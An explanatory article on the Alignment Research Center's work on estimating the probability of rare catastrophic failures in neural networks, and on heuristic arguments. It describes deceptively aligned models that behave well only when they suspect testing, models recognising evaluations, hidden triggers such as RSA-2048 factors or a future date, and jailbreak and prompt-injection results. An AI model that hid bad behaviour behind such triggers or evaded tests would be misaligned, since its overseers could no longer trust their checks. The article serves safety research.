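# The Alignment Research Center's shift from adversarial training to tail-risk estimation and heuristic arguments

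## Why ARC thinks searching for bad inputs is not enough

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 and, after some time away, returned to lead it in the summer of 2026. ARC's main project is about neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training gradually adjusts. ARC wants to work out from the weights how likely a network is to do something disastrous, even if nobody has seen it do so, and then train the network until that likelihood is negligible. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano presents the project as a backup plan. He puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent.

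Ordinary training improves a network's average performance, so a network can score well even if it gives a disastrous answer to one request in a billion. That is tolerable for most products, but ARC is concerned with catastrophic behaviour, meaning behaviour that must never occur. Its 2024 essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example, and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as something bad but not catastrophic. To rule out catastrophe, developers need a worst-case guarantee, which is a claim about every input the system might meet, however unusual.

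Christiano also uses "worst case" in a second sense. In *My research methodology* he looks for training methods that would work whatever neural networks turn out to learn, so that nobody can tell a plausible story in which the method produces a badly misaligned system. He concedes that this is a much higher standard than usual. One plausible failure story counts against a method, whether or not anyone expects that failure to be common, which is why the arguments below use contrived examples.

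### Search, retrain, repeat

The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training. A red team of people or other AI systems searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves. Developers train the model until it behaves well on those inputs, and then the red team searches for more.

Adversarial training is current practice, and it gets results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated red-teaming agent. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other outside content, the share of attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. In separate tests of harmful requests, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, and the model still refused at high rates, so the training teaches more than how to resist known attacks. But about one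 injection attempt in 480 still succeeded. That failure rate is acceptable for prompt injection but far too high for actions that must never happen, and the remaining failures get harder to find as they get rarer.

Christiano had worried about this since at least early 2018, before ARC existed. He supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A thousandfold increase in effort would then find only about ten more failures, and the next ones would appear in the outside world, which is far more complicated than any test programme.

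### The engineering assistant

ARC builds its argument on a toy case. M is a powerful AI engineering assistant that takes a project description x and returns a suggested action, M(x). Its developers want it to help with engineering projects but never to suggest something that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. C is a catastrophe detector, a program that takes the suggested action and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Running C is practical during training but not on every output afterwards. If it were, the developers could block whatever C flagged.

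The last ingredient is D, a distribution over inputs, meaning a rule that fixes how likely each project description is. ARC wants to know

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

which is the probability that M, given an input from D, suggests something that C labels catastrophic. Once M, C and D are fixed, this number has a definite value. ARC counts that as a real advantage over its earlier work on "eliciting latent knowledge", where it had to predict facts about informal concepts, such as whether a diamond was still in a vault.

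The obvious way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to draw many inputs and count how many cause one. But Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, points out in *Low probability estimation* (2025) that with a budget of a billion runs, an event rarer than one in a billion will quite possibly never turn up. He cares about such tiny probabilities mainly because they depend on a particular input distribution D, and an input that is vanishingly rare under D can become common when circumstances change.

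### How a model can pass every test and still fail

ARC gives three reasons why a model may get through adversarial training and still behave catastrophically later. The simplest is that users with no ill intent try things the red team never considered, and some of these may cause a failure.

How much comfort should a clean test record give, even if users behave exactly as the testers did? Evan Hubinger worked out a simple version in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which he wrote at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in n training steps and then runs for m steps in deployment, with the same fixed chance of failure at every step. If every possible failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

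m / (m + n + 1).

If a model passes every test and is then used as many times as it was tested, the probability of at least one failure in use is about one half. With a thousand times more uses than tests, it is about 99.9 per cent. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since it treats a model that fails half the time as just as likely as one that hardly ever fails, and a careful developer would begin with better odds. But it is hard to avoid the risk growing with m, the number of uses. Passing the tests is reassuring only when tests far outnumber uses, and a popular product will have more uses than tests.

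Some users also look for failures on purpose. They can spend more effort than the developer did, and they can test the finished model. ARC notes that people often "jailbreak" AI systems (get them to break their own rules) soon after release, despite the developers' efforts to prevent it.

ARC's remaining reason is that a capable system might avoid catastrophic actions whenever it suspects that it is in training. ARC calls a system deceptively aligned if it has harmful aims and pretends to be benign so that it can act on them later. Red-teaming such a system differs from debugging an ordinary program because the system's good behaviour depends on someone testing it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the danger could arise without any long-term scheme. If developers penalise bad behaviour in test environments, they may get a model that still chases reward and has only become better at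 avoiding penalties.

This matters because models can tell tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. The benchmark measures whether models can recognize a test when asked. Li and colleagues leave open whether models consider the question unprompted, or behave differently because of the answer.

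A model can already make a test unreliable just by recognising that it is being tested. In September 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported on an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model. Apollo found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated so often that its low rate of misbehaviour provided little evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its own alignment results. A good score is therefore consistent with both a benign model and a deceptive one, though none of this shows that Astra is deceptive.

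### A trigger that nobody can pull

Christiano's sharpest example is a hypothetical model that checks every input for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring contest. Nobody has published the factors. The model behaves badly if it finds them and perfectly otherwise. The check takes one multiplication, but producing an input that passes it requires factoring RSA-2048. A red team could therefore understand the model completely, down to the line that contains the trigger, and still be unable to produce a bad input. If someone publishes the factors, the model will sooner or later receive them in an input and behave badly.

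Hubinger generalised the case, arguing that a deceptive model can tie its bad behaviour to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about, which is often true of the date. In Hilton's version, the model uses the news articles it receives to work out whether it is 2032 yet. Testers can change the dates on old articles, but an intelligent system may notice that the rest of the news does not fit. Hilton's cryptographic variant uses a hash function, which scrambles an input into a string of digits. It may be infeasible to find an input that produces a long run of zeros, even though computing the string for any given input is quick.

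The date trigger is more natural than the RSA-2048 trigger and poses much the same problem for a search for bad inputs, though a less absolute one. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a real model using RSA-2048.

### Asking less of the adversary

Christiano responded by making the adversary's job easier, an approach Hubinger took up in 2019. Under relaxed adversarial training, the adversary can describe an input instead of producing one. Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which the adversary can write without knowing the factors. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in the situation described, and training penalises the model if it would.

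Christiano set two conditions for this to work. Whenever the model has a bad input, it must be easy for the adversary to come up with a pseudo-input that exposes the problem. It must also be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs. Giving the adversary more freedom helps meet the first condition but makes the second harder to meet. If the adversary may describe anything at all, it can propose "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", and no model could pass.

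Christiano wanted to restrict which descriptions count, but Hubinger preferred to weight them. His penalty multiplies the probability that a description comes true in deployment by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. An absurd description therefore adds little to the penalty, because the first probability is close to zero. He proposed having an "amplified" version of the model, one given extra help, including from humans at least in the early stages, estimate both probabilities. By 2019, then, the proposal already depended on estimating the probability of behaviour that nobody could produce on demand. These estimates were judgments by a strengthened copy of the system under suspicion, and ARC's later work tries to replace such judgments with a calculation.

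### What a red team's failures leave out

Any process a red team uses to make up inputs defines a distribution D. Even if the team makes a billion attempts and finds nothing, its next attempt still has a definite probability of success, P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D, which may be above zero. ARC proposes to estimate this probability directly.

This lets the red team leave open details that it previously had to get exactly right. For example, testers cannot forge a convincing future newspaper for the model that waits for 2032, because they do not know who will be president. Hilton suggests that they leave the name and every other detail they are unsure of to chance, so that the range of possible newspapers includes one that would fool the model, without their needing to identify it.

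ARC applies the same approach to deception. Suppose a deceptively aligned assistant mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion inputs. A red team that tries a billion inputs has about a one in a thousand chance of catching it. A benign assistant has nothing to hide, so it would trigger C only if it came up with a catastrophic plan by accident, and ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for that. Both assistants are very unlikely to trigger C, but the probability should be far higher for the deceptive one. If the gap is as wide as ARC expects, a crude estimate is enough to tell them apart. The estimator only has to detect that a model would choose to cause a catastrophe under some conditions, not calculate how often a benign model would cause one by accident.

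This works only if the deceptive model misbehaves on some input from D, and it may not. ARC describes a system that waits for one particular opportunity that the red team does not know about or cannot construct. The RSA-2048 trigger is a similar case, and sceptics have also used it to argue against estimation. ARC hopes to understand the likely inputs at least as well as the AI system does, so that its estimate also covers anything the system is waiting for.

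The detector, C, must also meet several conditions, and ARC does not yet know how to build one that does. Even a low chance of recognising a catastrophic action would be enough to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. But if C has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, and M can identify them, M can take those actions and still look benign. If C flags harmless actions more often than a deceptive model acts catastrophically, the false alarms will hide the difference between the two models. It must also be possible for a useful assistant to almost never trigger C, since otherwise training could not produce one.

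Someone still has to choose the distribution D. When Hilton presented the idea in 2025, listeners asked why a probability measured on one distribution should be any guide to a more hostile one, and how anyone would find a distribution that contains the trigger. Hilton replied that every form of adversarial training has to imagine plausible situations, but was not sure that this was a very good answer. It seems fair as far as it goes. Guessing roughly what situations might arise is easier than faking one exactly, but a red team that never thinks of the right kind of situation will get a reassuring estimate for the wrong D.

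Finally, the estimate must be feasible to compute. ARC accepts that no practical algorithm can produce accurate estimates of this kind in general, but it is betting that rougher estimates, good enough to expose deliberate catastrophe, are easier to get.

If ARC's approach works, most of adversarial training stays in place. An adversary still searches, but for distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, and retraining continues until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC drops only the requirement that someone find a bad input. It describes its estimators as a way of carrying out relaxed adversarial training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of its researchers, describes the same plan. ARC hopes to finish by estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from the learned algorithm itself and then optimising the model against that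 estimate, without needing even one sample in which the model behaves catastrophically.

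## How to estimate a probability without finding an example

To estimate how often a network fails without ever seeing it fail, ARC needs rules for deriving the estimate from the network's structure. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for such rules in the rough arguments mathematicians make when they cannot prove something.

Many of these arguments rest on a default that Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. If you know the average of X and the average of Y but nothing about how the two are related, you estimate the average of XY as E[X] × E[Y], where E stands for the average. For events, the same default gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). The default applies only until someone points out a connection between the two. The mathematician Terence Tao stated much the same rule in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues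 asked in their 2022 paper whether an algorithm could apply it reliably.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the number two above it has about the same chance. If the two events are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Near 10,000, that is roughly one pair in every hundred numbers. The estimate grows without limit as N grows, which suggests that the pairs never run out, though mathematicians had no proof of this in 2022.

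Accounting for more structure changes the estimate. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Corrections for other divisors lower the estimate, and together the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30 per cent.

Sometimes a correction completely overturns the estimate. The same reasoning predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that are one apart, and infinitely many in total. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A subtler case is the equation a³ + b³ = c³. The presumption of independence gives probability 1 that it has a solution in positive whole numbers, but none exists. The estimate fails because any one solution would generate infinitely many others, so solutions do not occur independently.

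Both wrong answers came with a probability of 1. The probabilities allow for bad luck but not for a connection that nobody has noticed. An estimate of this kind for an AI system would have the same weakness, so a tiny probability of catastrophe would mean that nobody had found a reason to expect one.

### Weaker than proof

ARC accepts this weakness because proving an estimate requires ruling out every connection that could make it wrong, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues doubt that researchers can expect to prove even very simple properties of very small networks. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, usually aims at explanations that people can understand, and some networks may not have any. Heuristic arguments are meant to be a third option. A program could check them, as it checks a proof, but they would yield only a best guess.

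Such a guess can be made about whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a hash function with a 256-bit output, return all zeros. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. No search could settle whether such an input exists. The trigger in Hilton's example is of this sort, and a red team cannot produce it.

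Christiano and colleagues define the algorithm they want, a heuristic estimator, by comparing it with a proof checker. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a number, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). If the set is empty, it returns a default estimate. The estimator takes a set of arguments because a later argument can undermine an earlier one, whereas one valid proof is enough to establish a statement.

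A small circuit shows an argument at work. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent coin flips, each 1 or 0, and consider

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃).

Each bracket is 1 with probability 1/4, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Then someone points out that both brackets use x₂, so they aren't independent. The circuit outputs 1 only when all three flips are 1, so the correct probability is 1/8.

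Under this definition, an algorithm that ran the circuit on random inputs and averaged the results would also count as a heuristic estimator. ARC wants a narrower kind, which it now calls mechanistic (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the only available argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output, and the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tried. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred known cases but doesn't extrapolate from them without a structural reason. The sampler is probably closer to the truth in this example, but ARC argues that if the network outputs 1 everywhere, there should be a short explanation of why, and the estimator should return 1 once it has that explanation.

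The 2022 paper suggests using heuristic arguments in machine learning to estimate the risk of rare failures and to work out why a model makes its predictions. ARC initially concentrated on the second use. Its late-2022 plan, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aimed to detect when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason, such as when a diamond appears safe because a thief has tampered with the camera. Tail risk became a main application with the 2024 essay.

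### What the estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up as averages do: Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y), given the same arguments.
- For every proof that X is at least 0, there is a heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
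- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X) × Ẽ(Y).

They knew of no estimator that had all six properties. Two of the properties are still informal, since nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

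The paper's own candidate, cumulant propagation, tracks correlations among groups of quantities, but it fails to respect proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, is 0.9 for X and Y and 0.9 for Y and Z, but nobody has computed it for X and Z. The method assumes the missing covariance is 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. Using 0.81 instead fixes this case. For correlations among more quantities, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoided an exponential increase in computing time.

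Although it would be attractive for a valid argument never to make an estimate worse, Christiano and colleagues deliberately left this property off their list. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the estimate for their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is +1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate away from it. Anyone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this. For some quantities, selected arguments can keep the estimate swinging back and forth forever. Christiano and colleagues think only badly behaved quantities have this problem, and concede that the whole project would be in doubt if it were general.

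The paper therefore left its main question open: can any estimator accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones?

### Three conditions, each one in a million

Analyzing a model can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, the catastrophe detector C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing them coincide would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Measuring each condition separately takes about a million samples, so roughly 3 million are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which can then be multiplied.

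This shortcut depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A model trying to cause a catastrophe might well satisfy all three conditions on purpose, so an estimator that presumed independence would miss the case ARC worries about. The estimator would need an argument that accounts for the model's choice.

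### Passing a bell curve through the network

ARC's 2024 essay turned the idea into a procedure for neural networks. A network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, called activations, and produces the next list. The procedure tracks a simplified description of how these numbers vary. In its Gaussian version, the description is a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, fixed by a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair:

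1. Join the model M and the detector C into one large network, whose output is C's verdict.
2. Describe the inputs by a Gaussian distribution.
3. Calculate the means and covariances that the next layer's activations would have if that description were right.
4. Replace the actual distribution of those activations, which is usually no longer Gaussian, with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances.
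5. Repeat this for every layer, then read off the probability that the last distribution assigns to the output 1.

A standard justification for the replacement in step 4 is that, of all Gaussians, the one with the same means and covariances as the actual distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. This divergence is a common measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

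The 2022 paper had already described this method as covariance propagation. The method gives the correct answer for the small circuit. The two brackets have a covariance of 1/16, and adding that to the product of their means, which is also 1/16, gives 1/8.

Tail probabilities are harder to estimate. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. If its input follows a standard bell curve, its output exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws. Replacing the output's distribution with a Gaussian that has exactly the same mean and variance lowers the estimate to about once in three billion, so this single replacement makes the event look almost 100,000 times rarer than it is.

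ARC's other version describes each layer's activations as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and its strength varies independently of the others. Interpretability researchers already extract similar features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on samples of activations. But the samples are unlikely to include a catastrophe, so ARC would fit each layer's features to the distribution calculated for the previous layer. With this method, a feature still scores well if it describes typical behaviour. A "lethality" feature might reveal a lot about catastrophes but barely improve the score, and ARC left open what measure should be used instead.

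### Two flaws that ARC found

ARC found two faults in the framework itself that better distributions would not fix. One is that it discards information about how earlier layers computed their results. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no visible pattern. The first layer takes x and passes on both x and y = h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y. The two always match, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1.

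The procedure gives 0.5. Its description of the first layer's output is too simple to capture how y depends on x, so it treats y as a coin flip independent of x. At the second layer it treats h(x) as another independent coin flip, and two such flips agree half the time. If the second layer instead output 1 when the values differed, the procedure would still give 0.5, although the true probability would be 0. ARC concluded that an estimator must describe all the layers together so that it can detect when two of them do the same computation.

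A probability distribution over the activations of all the layers together may include combinations that no input could produce. If it does, and the network checks its own activations for consistency, the estimate will include failures of those checks that never occur in reality. Allowing only combinations that some input produces avoids this, but the distribution then amounts to one over real inputs, and the estimate can be above zero only if those include a catastrophic input.

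Requiring a distribution over real inputs is too strict, as ARC shows using a function on N possible inputs. There is a 50 per cent chance that the function is 0 everywhere and a 50 per cent chance that it is 1 on exactly one input, and telling which is computationally hard. A reasonable estimate of its average is 1/2 × 1/N = 1/(2N). Because nobody knows which input to include, or whether there is one, a distribution over real inputs will usually give 0, which is no better than the estimate from a red team that has searched and found nothing.

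ARC suggested that an estimate need not come from any single distribution. An estimator might track only summary figures such as means and covariances, even if no distribution could have all of them at once, as long as nobody knows of a specific contradiction. But this brings back the problem from 2022, because such figures can lead an estimator to give a negative estimate for a square.

### The objection from computational hardness

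There is also a general reason to doubt that any such estimator can work. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The best known of them is 3-SAT. It asks whether any setting of some true-or-false variables satisfies a formula such as

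(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Here 20 of the 32 settings satisfy the formula, so a random setting satisfies it with probability 5/8. For large formulas, it is hard even to tell whether this probability is above zero. A network could behave catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies such a formula, so an accurate estimator for all networks would solve 3-SAT.

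Rough estimates are easy, though. A random setting satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. If the clauses are independent, it satisfies a formula with C clauses with probability (7/8)ᶜ. For the formula above, this gives 0.67, while the true value is 0.625. ARC describes refinements to this estimate. One averages over the number of true variables, because settings with many true variables tend to satisfy many clauses at once if most variables appear without "not". Another, from Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), combines evidence from individual variables by linear regression. It has a lower average error but can return probabilities below 0 or above 1.

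ARC defends its bet on rough estimates by considering how training produced the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when its input satisfies a formula F. If F was chosen at random, (7/8)ᶜ is exactly right on average over such formulas, and ARC considers it a reasonable estimate even though the true probability for this F may differ. If the training process favoured formulas that are easy to satisfy, the estimate could be badly wrong, but the process would then have used some information about F that an estimator could also use.

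Knowing how a formula was built can change the estimate greatly. For a random formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the estimated probability that a random setting satisfies it is about 10⁻⁵⁸. Now suppose someone picked a secret setting and used only clauses that it satisfies. At least one of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings then works, so the probability is at least about 10⁻³⁰. This may be very hard to discover from the finished formula, but anyone who watched its construction would know. ARC hopes to build its estimate similarly during training, starting from the assumption that the network is random and updating the estimate as training changes the network.

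ARC offers this as a hope and has not proved the central step. Training can give a network structure without producing a description of that structure, so an efficient training process does not guarantee an equally efficient way to explain the network. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that such a way exists, and it would accept using as much compute to find an explanation as was used in training. One possible approach is to search for a shorter program that rebuilds the network, but ARC calls it "unclear" whether such a search could keep pace with training. In its 2022 plan, ARC wrote of finding explanations by any method that "there's a good chance that it won't be possible". ARC also has not proved that an estimate based on everything the training process used would be accurate enough to tell a deceptive model from a benign one.

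## What the experiments of 2024 to 2026 found

ARC first tested its ideas on small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one, two or four layers. These models read text as tokens (words or parts of words) and give each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton had each model always output the token with the highest logit. They chose a rare token to stand in for a catastrophe and estimated how often the model would output it.

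Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. One produces random English words, another produces fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and a third starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capitals. In each distribution, the token at every position is drawn independently of the others. They developed their methods on four distributions and saw much the same results on the other four.

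The reference values came from running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. The experiments then used up to 256 tokens whose frequency in those runs was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, and in that many runs plain sampling usually never produces a given token from this set. The reference values are themselves rough at the bottom of the range, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

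If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the error is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 when the estimate is right. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so false reassurance costs more than a false alarm. An estimate of 0 would score infinity. To avoid that, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a simple curve, fitted on the other tokens from the same distribution.

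### Two ways to reach a rare event

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare token more likely, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 500 times more likely, each occurrence of the token on that input counts as 1/500 of an occurrence. The correction keeps the estimate right on average, but the method saves samples only if the new distribution favours the inputs that contribute most to the token's original probability.

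Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling estimates how much each possible input token would raise the target's logit, and makes the helpful tokens more common. It picks each token independently, so it can miss combinations, such as when the target's logit is high only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the target's logit. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for jailbreaking language models.

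Activation extrapolation does not need an input that produces the target. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal values, and reads the target's probability off the tail. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is more elaborate:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 ordinary inputs and record the 512 activations from which it computes its logits.
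2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector of rescaled activations that would make the model output the target token. If the activations followed a bell curve, this would be the likeliest way for the target to appear.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction, a, and a remainder, b.
5. Pair every a with every b, which gives n² artificial vectors, about 4.3 billion, and work out what share of them would produce the target.

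Sorting the a parts allows the successful pairs to be counted without checking every pair, so the 65,536 runs of the model are still the largest part of the computation.

The pairing relies on the presumption of independence. By construction, a and b are uncorrelated, and the method assumes that they are also fully independent. Pairing works best when both parts contribute equally to the target. If only a matters, pairing doesn't help, and an event with probability p still takes about 1/p samples. In an idealised case with equal contributions, about 1/√p samples are enough. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million.

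### Importance sampling won

The table gives the average error over the eight distributions. The best constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would return 0 for nearly every token.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
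| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, though Gaussian Logit Difference barely did. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by the squared error of the logarithm. On the four-layer model, those scores correspond to typical errors of a factor of 5 for Metropolis–Hastings, 9 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 14 for the constant guess.

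Scores varied a lot with the type of text, which the averages don't show. On the four-layer model, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat Metropolis–Hastings on Spanish text, 1.77 to 2.19. On prompts with a repeating pattern, such as "A for American R for Return", it scored 2.39, hardly better than the constant's 2.50, while Metropolis–Hastings scored 0.55.

Many more samples improved Quadratic Logit Decomposition's estimates only up to a point, and the method remained less accurate than importance sampling. Extra samples would compensate for an uneven split between a and b, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the assumption that a and b are independent.

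### Why ARC still wanted something else

Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target, so it is at least as hard as red-teaming. The experiment suited it in this respect, because every target token had already appeared in random sampling. For a model that computes SHA-256, importance sampling would find no inputs that produce the target, but treating the output as random would still give a good estimate of the target's probability.

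The choice of estimator also matters for ARC's plan to train models to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Minimising a probability estimate is therefore more general than adversarial training. Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't correspond to any red-teaming method, so training to lower its estimate would be a new kind of training. Wu and Hilton proposed this but did not test it.

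Other groups have also worked on rare events, mostly by improving how they sample. Wu and Hilton cite a 2019 method by Webb and colleagues for image classifiers, which also needs to find failing inputs. They also cite two 2024 papers, by Phuong and colleagues and by Højmark and colleagues, on estimating a language model's success rate on capability tests it rarely passes. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that a more advanced sampler, Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten both importance samplers in the experiment. Better sampling can measure how common a failure is once a search can reach it, but it doesn't help when a search can't, as with the RSA-2048 trigger.

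Latent adversarial training, an existing technique, avoids the search for inputs. It looks for changes to a model's activations that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to withstand them. ARC compares this to sampling from the model's usual activations with Gaussian noise added.

The 2024 setting was also far from the one ARC cares about. Developers could block a single dangerous token with a filter. A real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of outputs or actions, and real text doesn't consist of independent tokens.

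### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC set a standard for judging its estimators, which is that they should be at least as accurate as random sampling given the same time. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, of length at most proportional to the number of weights, that lets an estimator meet this standard when working out the network's average output mechanistically.

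Sampling sets the standard as follows. Running 1/ε² random inputs through a network M and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. A mechanistic estimator G should do as well without taking longer. As stated, though, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, c, called the context. The explanation has to be fixed before c is chosen at random, and G must then estimate the average output for that c. The two bounds are

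running time: O(Time(M) / ε²)

error: E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

Here Time(M) is the time one run takes, and O(…) means "at most proportional to".

ARC defends the principle by arguing that sampling can be more accurate than the estimator only if it picks up a pattern that the explanation left out. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but does so 49 per cent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, and ARC argues that such a large difference must have a cause. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. If the explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

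The error bound alone guarantees little about rare events. If an event's probability is below about ε², an estimator that always answers 0 meets the bound. ARC is also relying on the hope that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, as it expects trained networks to have.

During 2025, ARC found algorithms that compete with sampling on several random problems. One estimates the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random 3-SAT formula. Another estimates how much of a high-dimensional space lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set.

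### Estimating without running the network

ARC's main result so far came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues; Hilton's 2024 co-author was Gabriel Wu). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU to each result. The number n is the network's width. The task is to take one particular network with random weights and estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs.

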